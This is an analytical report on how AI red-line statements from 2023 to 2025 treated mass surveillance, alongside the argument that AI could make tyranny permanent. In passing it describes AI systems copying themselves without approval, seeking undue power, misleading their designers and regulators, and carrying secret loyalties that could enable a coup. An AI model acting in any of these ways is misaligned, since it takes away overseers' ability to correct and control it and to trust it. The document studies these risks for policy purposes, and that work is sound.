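# How AI red-line statements of 2023–2025 treated mass surveillance

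## What red lines are and how the statements are compared

Between 2023 and 2025, scientists, former heads of state and campaign groups published a series of statements on what artificial intelligence (AI) must never do and what people must never do with it. Many of the statements called these limits "red lines". In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that began in October 2023. The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines, none of which concerns surveillance: an AI system should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers and regulators about any of these.

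Eighteen months later, on 22 September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaign opened at the UN General Assembly. Its organisers offered mass surveillance as one example of a possible red line, along with autonomous weapons, social scoring and cyberattacks, according to AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). Some of the best-known signatories, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, had also signed the earlier document. The 2025 appeal they signed was short and did not mention surveillance; the example came from the organisers' accompanying material.

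Mass surveillance means monitoring all or large parts of a population without suspicion of particular individuals. Social scoring, which often appears beside it, means rating people on their conduct or traits, with consequences for how others treat them. Privacy groups have opposed both for years. Some writers on AI risk add the lock-in argument, which holds that AI surveillance could make oppressive rule permanent and so belongs among the catastrophic risks. The contrast between Beijing and New York raises the question of how far people who worry about AI catastrophe have adopted that argument.

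### Uses and behaviours

The website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A red line therefore differs from a moratorium, which is temporary, and from a risk threshold. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company may carry on once it has added enough safeguards. Laws are seldom as absolute as red lines. ARTICLE 19 (2024), an organisation that campaigns for freedom of expression, reviewed the bans on facial recognition that several American cities had adopted and found exemptions for criminal investigations, missing persons and accidental receipt of data, among others.

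A use red line limits what people, companies or states may do with AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post published on the OECD's AI policy blog when the Global Call began, gives a ban on mass surveillance in public spaces as its leading example. Under such a ban, nobody may use an AI system for that surveillance, even if the system is capable of it. A behaviour red line limits what the AI system itself may do or be able to do, whoever instructs it. The standard example is a ban on self-copying without permission. China Daily reported that Russell explained the appeal of behaviour red lines to reporters in January 2025. He said a general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what safety means, but people can write down some things they definitely do not want it to do.

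Red lines on uses and red lines on behaviours call for different enforcement. Russell and eight fellow members of a World Economic Forum council explain the difference in *AI red lines*, which the Forum published in March 2025. Governments would typically police uses after the fact, with penalties, as they do other human conduct. For behaviours, they could also impose design requirements before a system goes on sale, as they do for aircraft and nuclear plants.

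Surveillance can be a red line on an AI's behaviour as well as on its use, so the Beijing list's focus on behaviours does not fully explain why it omits surveillance. Russell and the other council members listed only behaviours, and they included "no unauthorized surveillance" alongside self-replication and advice on weapons of mass destruction. The OECD blog post lists surveillance as both a use and a behaviour. The behaviour red line is much narrower, though. It covers an AI agent that spies through a webcam or tracks the neighbours while doing a task for its user. A government that has authorised its own mass monitoring would not obviously breach it, so the use red line is the one that matters for the lock-in argument.

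The Global Call's own categories are imprecise in places. Its organisers list weapons of mass destruction under behaviours, but their suggested wording would forbid people to deploy systems that help with such weapons.

### The terms of comparison

The Beijing statement, the World Economic Forum list and the Global Call's examples all include autonomous replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. These two items are therefore a convenient benchmark for judging how seriously a statement's drafters take surveillance.

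AI safety researchers call the weapons danger "uplift", which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines as an increase in human capability that results from access to AI. The danger therefore depends on how much further someone gets towards a biological or chemical weapon with the system than without it, and a chatbot that repeats a textbook may add nothing. The Beijing signatories accordingly drew their line at a substantial increase in the ability to design such weapons. That line is still hard to place because, as Russell and the other World Economic Forum contributors conceded, what counts as effective advice depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking.

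Autonomous replication is when an AI system copies itself without human approval. The system would have to obtain new hardware and move its code and weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) onto it. The IDAIS prohibition also covers an AI system that builds new systems of similar or greater ability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes variants too, and counts the ability to maintain copies as well as to create them.

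Replication raises fears of loss of control because a system with copies on many machines is harder to switch off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control", and lists replication among the precursor abilities that researchers should track. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. Irreversibility is central to the Singapore definition, as it is to the lock-in argument, though the lock-in argument concerns a human regime that nobody can remove.

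Several of the statements came out of unofficial diplomacy. Track II dialogues bring together former officials and experts who hold no government post. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials, as China-US Focus explains. R. David Edelman, a former American official who has spent seven years in one such dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that its value is in letting participants explore ideas while their governments keep "total deniability". However, nothing they agree on commits anyone. Such talks have become common, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites the group Concordia AI's count of twelve on AI between China and the West. Red lines suit the format. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists agreement on red lines among the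 subjects that Chinese and American experts could discuss with little risk of giving away sensitive capabilities.

### Two camps, with people in both

AI safety advocates are people and groups mainly concerned with catastrophic or existential harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Human rights advocates judge AI mainly by its effects on protected rights such as privacy, free expression, freedom of assembly and due process. They were calling for bans on particular AI technologies well before the Beijing meeting, and San Francisco banned its city departments from using facial recognition in 2019. ARTICLE 19 found that campaigners make three main arguments for such bans: that the technology violates human rights in ways no safeguard can repair, that it widens the gap in power between institutions and individuals, and that it makes mistakes. Some campaigners distrust the last argument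 because improving a system's accuracy would remove this objection while also making the system better at surveillance.

Nobody has directly measured the divide between these two camps, but *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures a related one in research. It uses keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 into safety, ethics (fairness, accountability and other present harms) or a mixture. About 83% of collaborations stayed inside one field, but 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers counted as mixed. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because an author needed only a little vocabulary from each field to count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller also report that critics of safety research say talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms,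 while critics of ethics research say its calls for justice are too vague for engineers to act on.

Some people belong to both camps. Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, signed the statement from the September 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. A year later she signed the Global Call. A coalition that includes her may name surveillance even if none of its safety advocates have changed their minds about what counts as a catastrophe.

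### Three questions for every statement

This report compares the statements by whether they name mass surveillance, whether they give it the same standing as weapons uplift and autonomous replication, and whether they include it because it violates rights, because it could lead to permanent rule, or without giving a reason.

A statement counts as naming mass surveillance only if it mentions it explicitly. The signed text of the Global Call does not qualify, because it warns of "systematic human rights violations", which could include mass surveillance but could equally refer to torture or discrimination in hiring. A ban on social scoring does not qualify either, because an insurer can score its customers without watching a whole population.

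Standing depends on where in a document the words appear. A prohibition in the text that people signed carries the most weight, because each signatory has accepted it. A list of prohibitions that an organisation issues as its own demands binds that organisation but is weaker evidence of what its allies accept. A prohibition given only as an example carries less weight still. The Global Call's organisers, for instance, state that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that their answers may not reflect the views of every signatory. A mention of surveillance as a background harm, with no prohibition attached, carries the least weight. Surveillance is compared with the other two dangers in the same document, so where all three are only examples, it has equal standing, even if that standing is low.

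The reason a statement gives matters most, because a statement can name mass surveillance, and rank it beside bioweapons, on grounds of rights alone. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, calls for red lines on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing because these practices undermine autonomy and reduce people to objects of control (GPD, 2026). That objection applies equally to a surveillance state that will collapse within ten years. The lock-in argument depends on a further claim, that surveillance would prevent the state from ever collapsing. Someone can accept the rights argument and think this claim far-fetched, so signing a call to ban surveillance is not evidence that they believe in lock-in.

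A statement counts as making the lock-in argument only if it explicitly refers to permanence, irreversibility or entrenchment. In one borderline case, civil society groups told ARTICLE 19 that facial recognition can contribute to moves towards authoritarian governance. This warning goes beyond harm to individual privacy, but it does not count, because many authoritarian governments have fallen and warning that one may arise does not imply that it would be permanent.

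### How much an omission proves

A statement's silence about surveillance is weaker evidence that its signatories were unconcerned than it seems. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers who had published on AI, and 1,345 of them rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. For authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% answered "substantial" or "extreme", the same share as for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. If the scientists in Beijing were at all like these researchers, they may well have worried about surveillance even though their list included weapons and left it out. However, respondents may have rated a scenario as concerning because they thought it likely or because they thought it would be disastrous, and the control they were concerned about need not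 have been permanent.

Authors also omit topics because they expect others to cover them. Bengio and colleagues covered privacy and bias in the 2025 edition of their report but dropped both in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other assessments, including one by a UN panel. A text that scientists from rival states must all sign will contain only what every one of them can accept, which may be much less than what most of them think.

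An omission is evidence of what a group chose to put forward together. It is stronger evidence in a long list than in a single sentence, and stronger still if the same people leave surveillance out repeatedly over several years. The Beijing signatories called their March 2024 list of five red lines "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it at future meetings, so what they added later is a fairer test of their views than that list alone.

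## The argument that AI surveillance could make a regime permanent

The lock-in argument starts from the ways dictatorships end. George Orwell listed four in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: a foreign power conquers the rulers, misgovernment drives the masses to revolt, a discontented middle group grows strong enough to take over, or the rulers lose the will to govern. The last has often happened when a dictator died and the next leader was less willing to use terror. Orwell wrote that a ruling class that could guard against all four would stay in power permanently.

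Writers on AI risk argue that AI could block each of these ways a regime can end. It would make watching everyone cheap, so the police could find the organisers of a revolt before anyone joined them. It could replace soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or join plots, with machines that obey. It could carry out a ruler's aims after the ruler's death, so that no reformer inherits the state. A regime with a large enough lead in AI could also conquer or intimidate the foreign countries that might otherwise bring it down. If all of these ways were blocked, nobody could ever undo the damage, so some writers rank such a regime with human extinction.

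These steps need very different technology. Police could do much of the watching with tools that already exist. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a government that records every conversation in public places. Such recordings used to be of little use because nobody could listen to them all, but AI could transcribe them and work out which citizens are disloyal. This surveillance mainly makes revolts harder. It also helps the ruler against plots within the elite, though somebody still has to make the arrests, and the ruler has to trust whoever runs the system.

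A regime would need weapons that fight without human crews to replace its army. To preserve its ruler's aims for generations, it would need artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, and a reliable way to make the AGI pursue what its owner intended. Surveillance of the regime's own subjects does almost nothing against a foreign army. A ban on mass surveillance would therefore leave open several ways to make a regime permanent, unless the other steps turn out to depend on surveillance.

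### Caplan's doubts about the telescreen

The economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat", in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), is one of the earliest detailed versions of the argument, but it gives surveillance almost no weight. Caplan asked whether twentieth-century totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident, and concluded that they could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the system. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised Chinese agriculture, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed.

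Caplan thought the successors softened mainly because there were freer countries nearby. Senior officials could see that people there were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could keep its elite ignorant by shutting out the world, as North Korea does, but it would then fall behind its rivals until they could overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state that covered the whole planet would not face this choice. Caplan therefore named two great dangers: technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards world government.

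Caplan granted that Orwell's telescreen, a television that watches its viewers, would make dissent easier to root out. But he judged it "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because these regimes were already secure against their subjects. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts. Caplan worried more about brain scans that could expose such people and genetic engineering that could stop them from being born. He also worried that life extension could let a leader rule indefinitely, without a successor.

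Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. Cheap genetic screening for personality changes the estimate much less, to 3% if parents control the technology and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. He gave no figure for surveillance, and admitted that his numbers involve guesswork. He recommended leaving individuals free to use these technologies while heavily scrutinizing governments, and did not propose banning any of them.

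AI may make surveillance more important to a regime's stability than Caplan thought in 2008. A telescreen shows only what people do, but Amodei thinks a powerful AI could list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never say so or act on it. That is close to the mind-reading Caplan feared. If this worked on party officials, a regime could use surveillance to choose successors, and by Caplan's reasoning surveillance would matter a great deal. The officials would still have to want a hardliner, though. Caplan says Gorbachev reached the top because his colleagues had failed to make holding power their first priority, and a better way to detect dissent would not have changed that.

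### Machines that keep a ruler's aims

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) classifies permanent tyranny as an existential risk. He treats an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, whether through extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilisation survives but remains stuck in a form with little or no value. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord further divides dystopias by whether none, some or most of the people living in them want them. Orwell's Oceania is an enforced dystopia, which some people want and the rest have to endure.

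This classification does not depend on surveillance, so it would include a regime that kept power through genetic engineering but exclude a surveillance state that fell after a century. Ord told the Los Angeles Review of Books that a situation humanity could never escape may still sound technologically impossible, but that current trends would not have to change much to produce one. The policy recommendations at the end of his book do not include a ban on AI surveillance.

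*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the boldest claim about duration. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, plausibly trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and the replacements want different things. An institution run by AI could keep consulting its founders' original instructions, because a computer file can stay the same indefinitely if many copies are stored and checked against each other for errors. This would solve the succession problem that Caplan thought decisive. Surveillance is at most one of the tasks such an institution would give its AI systems. The paper discusses feasibility and recommends no prohibition.

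Surveillance is more prominent in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside wrote at the Center for AI Safety, the group behind that year's one-sentence statement on extinction. They argue that surveillance, persuasive AI and autonomous weapons could together let a small group lock in its control over society, perhaps permanently. They class this concentration of power as malicious use and give it similar standing to bioterrorism. Their remedies for malicious use are better biosecurity, restricted access to dangerous systems, research on detecting misuse, and legal liability for developers. Biosecurity addresses only bioterrorism, and none of the remedies is a ban on surveillance. They also warn that governments afraid of AI in the wrong hands might overreact with intense surveillance and create the entrenched regime themselves.

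By 2025, some of the most detailed work on AI and tyranny had moved away from surveillance. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Its summary starts from the fact that even dictators need other people, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. AI systems that took over this work could be loyal to a single leader, openly or in secret. The summary lists weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, but not surveillance, among the superhuman abilities to which senior officials might gain exclusive access.

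They therefore propose that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier. Such principles could limit surveillance, but the main aim of the proposals is to stop any small group from controlling all the most capable AI.

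### Amodei's red line

In "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026, Amodei turned the argument into an explicit prohibition. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei describes four tools that could entrench autocracy: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. He writes that today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and that these people often have limits on how inhumane they are willing to be, which machines would not have. Surveillance would let the state detect pockets of disloyalty across billions of conversations and crush them before they grew.

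Of the four tools, domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda seem to him "bright red lines and entirely illegitimate". He thinks autonomous weapons and strategic advice can help democracies defend themselves, so he asks for extreme care and guardrails there rather than a ban. Of those who develop the lock-in argument in these works, only he calls for a prohibition on mass surveillance. He also wants the world to recognise that some uses of AI would permanently take away people's freedom.

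Amodei thinks the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, would probably still allow the US government to record conversations in public on a huge scale. He would support new civil liberties legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this. He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of powerful AI, and suggests that large-scale surveillance with it should in some cases count as a crime against humanity.

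Amodei's firmest red line covers only what democracies do to their own citizens. He wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to weaken autocracies from the inside. China worries him most, and his first remedy is to refuse to sell it chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He has a commercial interest in where that line is drawn, since Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, and surveillance became an issue in the company's contract dispute with the US government.

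In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei again writes of "potentially permanent" repression but treats surveillance differently from weapons. He proposes compulsory tests of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over these dangers. For surveillance, he would use privacy law to close the loophole that lets American authorities buy citizens' data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.

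This split has a practical rationale. Testers can check whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but monitoring a population mostly requires reading a lot of material and drawing inferences from it, which any useful model can do. The most likely offender is also the government itself, so its power to block models would offer little protection. A list of dangers to test for could therefore omit surveillance even if its writers thought surveillance could be catastrophic.

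### The case for watching everyone

Some of the same thinkers have considered mass surveillance as a protection against catastrophe. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed, but one may be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would want to use one, so to survive, that world would need police who could stop nearly every attempt in advance. If the danger came from states, it would also need much stronger global governance.

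Bostrom imagines such policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they come in. When the wearer seems to be doing something dangerous, the system passes the feed to a human officer, who decides whether to intervene. Bostrom recognises that a government with this equipment could very easily turn totalitarian, and he does not recommend it, but he argues that the possibility of a black ball should affect how people weigh the benefits and drawbacks of surveillance.

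In 2008, on the economics website Econlib, Caplan repeated his warning that turning to world government to manage catastrophic risks could pave the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. A footnote in his chapter reports that Bostrom had suggested to him privately that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's separate states do. Caplan replied that a democratic world government could itself decay, and that no free country would then remain outside it as a safety valve. Intensive policing might also radicalise some of those under surveillance and so increase the number who would misuse a dangerous invention.

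The disagreement matters for red lines because a red line allows no exceptions. Concern about catastrophe can lead people to support or oppose an absolute ban on mass surveillance. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics might one day require Bostrom's kind of monitoring has a reason to oppose a ban, even if they also fear what a dictator would do with that monitoring.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

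The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested part of the argument in "AI-tocracy" (2023). They compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local governments bought more facial recognition technology, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it, in the quarter after unrest in their area.

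It was harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Places that expect unrest may buy more cameras, so a simple comparison between places could make the cameras look useless or even harmful. The economists therefore used the weather, which can make protest more likely but does not depend on what the police have bought. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favored protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

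The suppliers also benefited, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government facial recognition contract, including products for commercial customers. Spending on repression helped advance the technology, which could in turn make repression more effective. This feedback loop is the part of the study most closely related to entrenchment.

The study falls well short of showing that surveillance could make a regime permanent. It compares Chinese localities over a few years in which the Communist Party's hold on power was secure, so it cannot show whether the party would have fallen without the cameras. It also measures unrest, whereas Caplan argued that a totalitarian regime can control its public without advanced surveillance as long as its leaders stay committed. A fall in protests is not evidence about whether senior officials have private doubts or who will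 succeed Xi Jinping. The count also relies on news reports, so a government that became better at hiding protests would appear to have prevented them.

### Succession, splits and stagnation

Even some people who take lock-in seriously think the case for it is thin. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, called lock-in one of the weakest points of that argument in his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*. He described his treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and his co-authors later supplied much of the missing analysis, but only for societies that have AGI. In *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a user of a forum for effective altruists asked for any plausible way to keep people under such a system for more than a hundred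 generations. One commenter suggested genetic engineering for docility, or surveillance combined with mind-reading, but gave no evidence that a state could make either work for that long.

Succession remains the most obvious weakness. A contributor to Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggested that dictators' heirs tend to be milder because a dictator eliminates everyone almost as ruthless on the way up and keeps crushing potential challengers once in power, leaving nobody as brutal to take over. The contributor thought North Korea might be an exception because a ruling family can groom its heirs. Another participant doubted that inheritance selects for effective brutality.

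Defenders of the lock-in argument can answer that the heir's character would matter less if an AI kept pursuing the founder's aims. But the founder would have to trust the AI to interpret those aims correctly in circumstances the founder never imagined. Making AI reliably do what its owner intends is also the central unsolved problem in preventing loss of control, so a founder who failed at it could lose control of the state to the AI.

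Elites can split long before a ruler dies. Generals and security chiefs have the means to remove a dictator, and the people who operate a surveillance system become another powerful group. The usual reply is that AI would replace these people as well. That would deprive human plotters of their troops, but it would also create a new way to seize power. Davidson and colleagues warn about AI systems with secret loyalties, and a dictator's AI could be loyal to the engineer who trained it. Such a coup might replace the ruler but leave the repressive system in place, so the possibility counts more against one dictator ruling permanently than against dictatorship lasting under a series of rulers.

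Economic failure would not necessarily end a totalitarian regime. In Caplan's account, communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Poverty threatened these regimes mainly when officials compared it with life abroad, or when it left the country too weak to compete. Totalitarian states also handle some dangers badly because subordinates are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI might ease both problems by doing productive work that a frightened population does poorly and by telling the ruler what officials dare not say, though it might equally learn to flatter the ruler as officials do.

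Much then depends on whether free countries survive alongside the regime. Caplan doubted that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world, because modern communications spread knowledge too quickly. Amodei fears that the leading country's advantage could grow, since each generation of AI can help build the next. He adds that even a balance of power might leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, each with AI strong enough to repress its own people. Caplan also thought that a few totalitarian blocs could last, because their elites would have nothing better to compare themselves with. The greatest threat to them would be a breakaway state that liberalised and made the others look bad.

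## Open letters on AI risk, 2023 and 2025

In 2020 Ord classed permanent tyranny with extinction, so the open letters of 2023 could have warned about both. The two letters that made AI risk front-page news that year do not mention surveillance or lasting tyranny. But in autumn 2025, an appeal that a group of experts wrote at the Vatican ruled out "unwarranted mass surveillance", and a call to prohibit superintelligence referred to civil liberties in its preamble.

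### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that has worked since 2014 on extreme risks from new technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter urged all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 (then OpenAI's newest model) for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. By early May, 27,565 people had signed.

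The letter presents its main worries as four questions: whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones, develop nonhuman minds that might outnumber, outsmart and replace them, and risk losing control of their civilisation. A later passage adds economic and political disruption, "especially to democracy". The letter does not list surveillance, weapons of mass destruction or autonomous replication as risks, although minds that "outnumber" humans would presumably have to replicate. It proposes tracking powerful AI systems, large pools of computing power and leaked models, rather than people.

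The 2023 letter's proposed remedy partly explains why it doesn't mention mass surveillance. A pause on training larger models would not affect a police force that already runs facial recognition, so the drafters had little reason to bring it up. But the letter's list of risks begins with propaganda, which existing systems could already spread. A government using language models to read everyone's messages would have fitted the letter just as well.

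Nine days later the institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff had written the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. To show that it also cared about present harms, the institute listed discrimination and bias, misinformation, the concentration of economic power, effects on labour, weaponisation and environmental damage. The list again omits surveillance, which is more significant here because the institute meant the list to show how broad its concerns were. The institute's supporting material does not discuss surveillance at all, though the same page does address weapons uplift, citing a 2022 experiment in which researchers showed that a model for designing medicines could design biochemical weapons instead.

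### Extinction in one sentence

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would call domestic mass surveillance a bright red line in 2026.

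The 2023 "Statement on AI Risk" prohibits nothing and names no use or behaviour of AI. It mentions pandemics and nuclear war to convey scale, and the signatories did not assert that AI would help anyone cause either. It does not mention surveillance, weapons uplift or replication, but these omissions prove little because the statement is only 22 words long.

The word "extinction" matters more. People who live under a permanent tyranny are not extinct, so the sentence did not cover that outcome, even if a signatory feared it most.

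When the Center for AI Safety released the best-known statement on AI extinction in 2023, it was also arguing on its website that surveillance could help lock in a regime's power. It did not ask signatories to endorse that argument. The BBC's *Artificial intelligence could lead to extinction, experts warn* summarised the disaster scenarios on the centre's website. In one, people use drug-discovery tools to make chemical weapons. In another, power over AI falls into fewer and fewer hands, which lets regimes "enforce narrow values through pervasive surveillance and oppressive censorship". The centre's fuller version, headed "Value lock-in", adds that people would be unlikely to overcome such a regime.

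Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that society could address both the present and future dangers of AI. In the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he named "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks and said that governments and the industry also needed to face the possibility that future AI would threaten human existence. He thought it reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*.

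Surveillance is not one of the three risks he named, though "malicious use" could include it. The Center for AI Safety does include it under that term on a later web page that condenses its overview of catastrophic risks, but the press release does not make the connection.

At least one critic of the statement also left out surveillance. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies the harms of AI already in use, told Popular Science that the warning was "self-serving hype" and a distraction from concrete harms. Baker's examples were algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and damage to the climate. One interview is thin evidence, but it suggests that surveillance was not the obvious example of a neglected present harm in May 2023, even to a critic focused on such harms.

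FLI had not helped to write the sentence but endorsed it the same day. *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) recommended international agreements modelled on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and biological weapons, an agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, licences for the most powerful systems, and a ban on publishing such systems openly unless they met strict safety requirements. None of its recommendations concerns surveillance, perhaps partly because FLI took nuclear and biological controls as its models. Those controls keep dangerous materials and knowledge away from people who might misuse them, and similar controls would do little to stop a government from watching its own citizens.

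### The Rome appeal

*Fraternity in the age of AI* was the first of the four texts to prohibit mass surveillance. It came from a working group at the third World Meeting on Human Fraternity, held in Rome and the Vatican in September 2025. Saint Peter's Basilica, two foundations and an association organised the meeting (Leo XIV, 2025, *Address to the Participants in the 3rd World Meeting on Human Fraternity*). The group presented the text on 12 September, ten days before the Global Call opened in New York, and addressed it to the Pope, global leaders and "all People of Good Will".

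A repost of the text, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025), lists eighteen drafters. They include Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Max Tegmark, the physicist who chairs FLI. The list also includes Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who directs an AI accountability laboratory in Dublin; Nnenna Nwakanma, a Nigerian digital rights activist; and Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a co-founder of The Ethical Tech Society. The Franciscan theologian Paolo Benanti was scientific coordinator, and the journalist Riccardo Luna ran the group. The Nobel laureates Maria Ressa and Giorgio Parisi and the philosopher Miguel Benasayag signed afterwards.

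In LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), one drafter describes several online meetings and then a session around a long table in the Vatican, which Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari followed remotely. The group went through the text line by line, paring down adjectives and arguing over commas in discussions that were at times heated. Their signatures therefore mean more than signatures on a letter that someone else wrote.

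The appeal sets out eleven "principles and red lines" without saying which are which. In summary, they are:

- AI must not threaten or diminish human life, dignity or fundamental rights.
- AI must remain a tool under human control, and nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on its safety and broad public consent.
- Humans alone bear responsibility, and AI cannot have legal personhood.
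- AI systems must never make life-or-death decisions.
- Developers must build in safety and ethics and submit to independent testing.
- Nobody should weaponise AI for domination, illegal wars of aggression, coercion, manipulation, social scoring or "unwarranted mass surveillance".
- Design should avoid catastrophic effects, including those that arise from deception or addiction.
- Nobody should monopolise the benefits of AI.
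- AI should not make people redundant or replaceable.
- AI must not endanger ecosystems.
- Companies and countries must avoid an irresponsible race.

Mass surveillance also appears in the preamble, in a list of serious risks attributed to the international scientific report on AI safety. The text does not mention biological or chemical weapons, or AI systems that copy themselves. Its closest provisions forbid illegal wars of aggression with AI and the building of "uncontrollable systems". The text therefore gives surveillance more prominence than either of the two benchmark dangers.

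The Rome list reverses the Beijing list of March 2024, which included weapons and replication but left out surveillance. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed both, and they are unlikely to have reversed their ranking of AI dangers in eighteen months. A better explanation for the difference is that they had to agree with Chinese scientists in Beijing and with digital rights campaigners in Rome.

The prohibition has a gap, however. "Unwarranted" could mean "without a court's warrant" or "unjustified", and either reading would leave some mass surveillance acceptable. Governments usually argue that their own programmes are lawful and necessary, and could do so here. The drafters also wrote that people "should not" use AI in this way, which is weaker than their statement that AI "must never" make life-or-death decisions. In the repost, governments and corporations "must never" weaponise AI for mass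 surveillance, with no qualifying adjective. Anyone who relied on that copy would credit the drafters with a stricter red line than the one they agreed.

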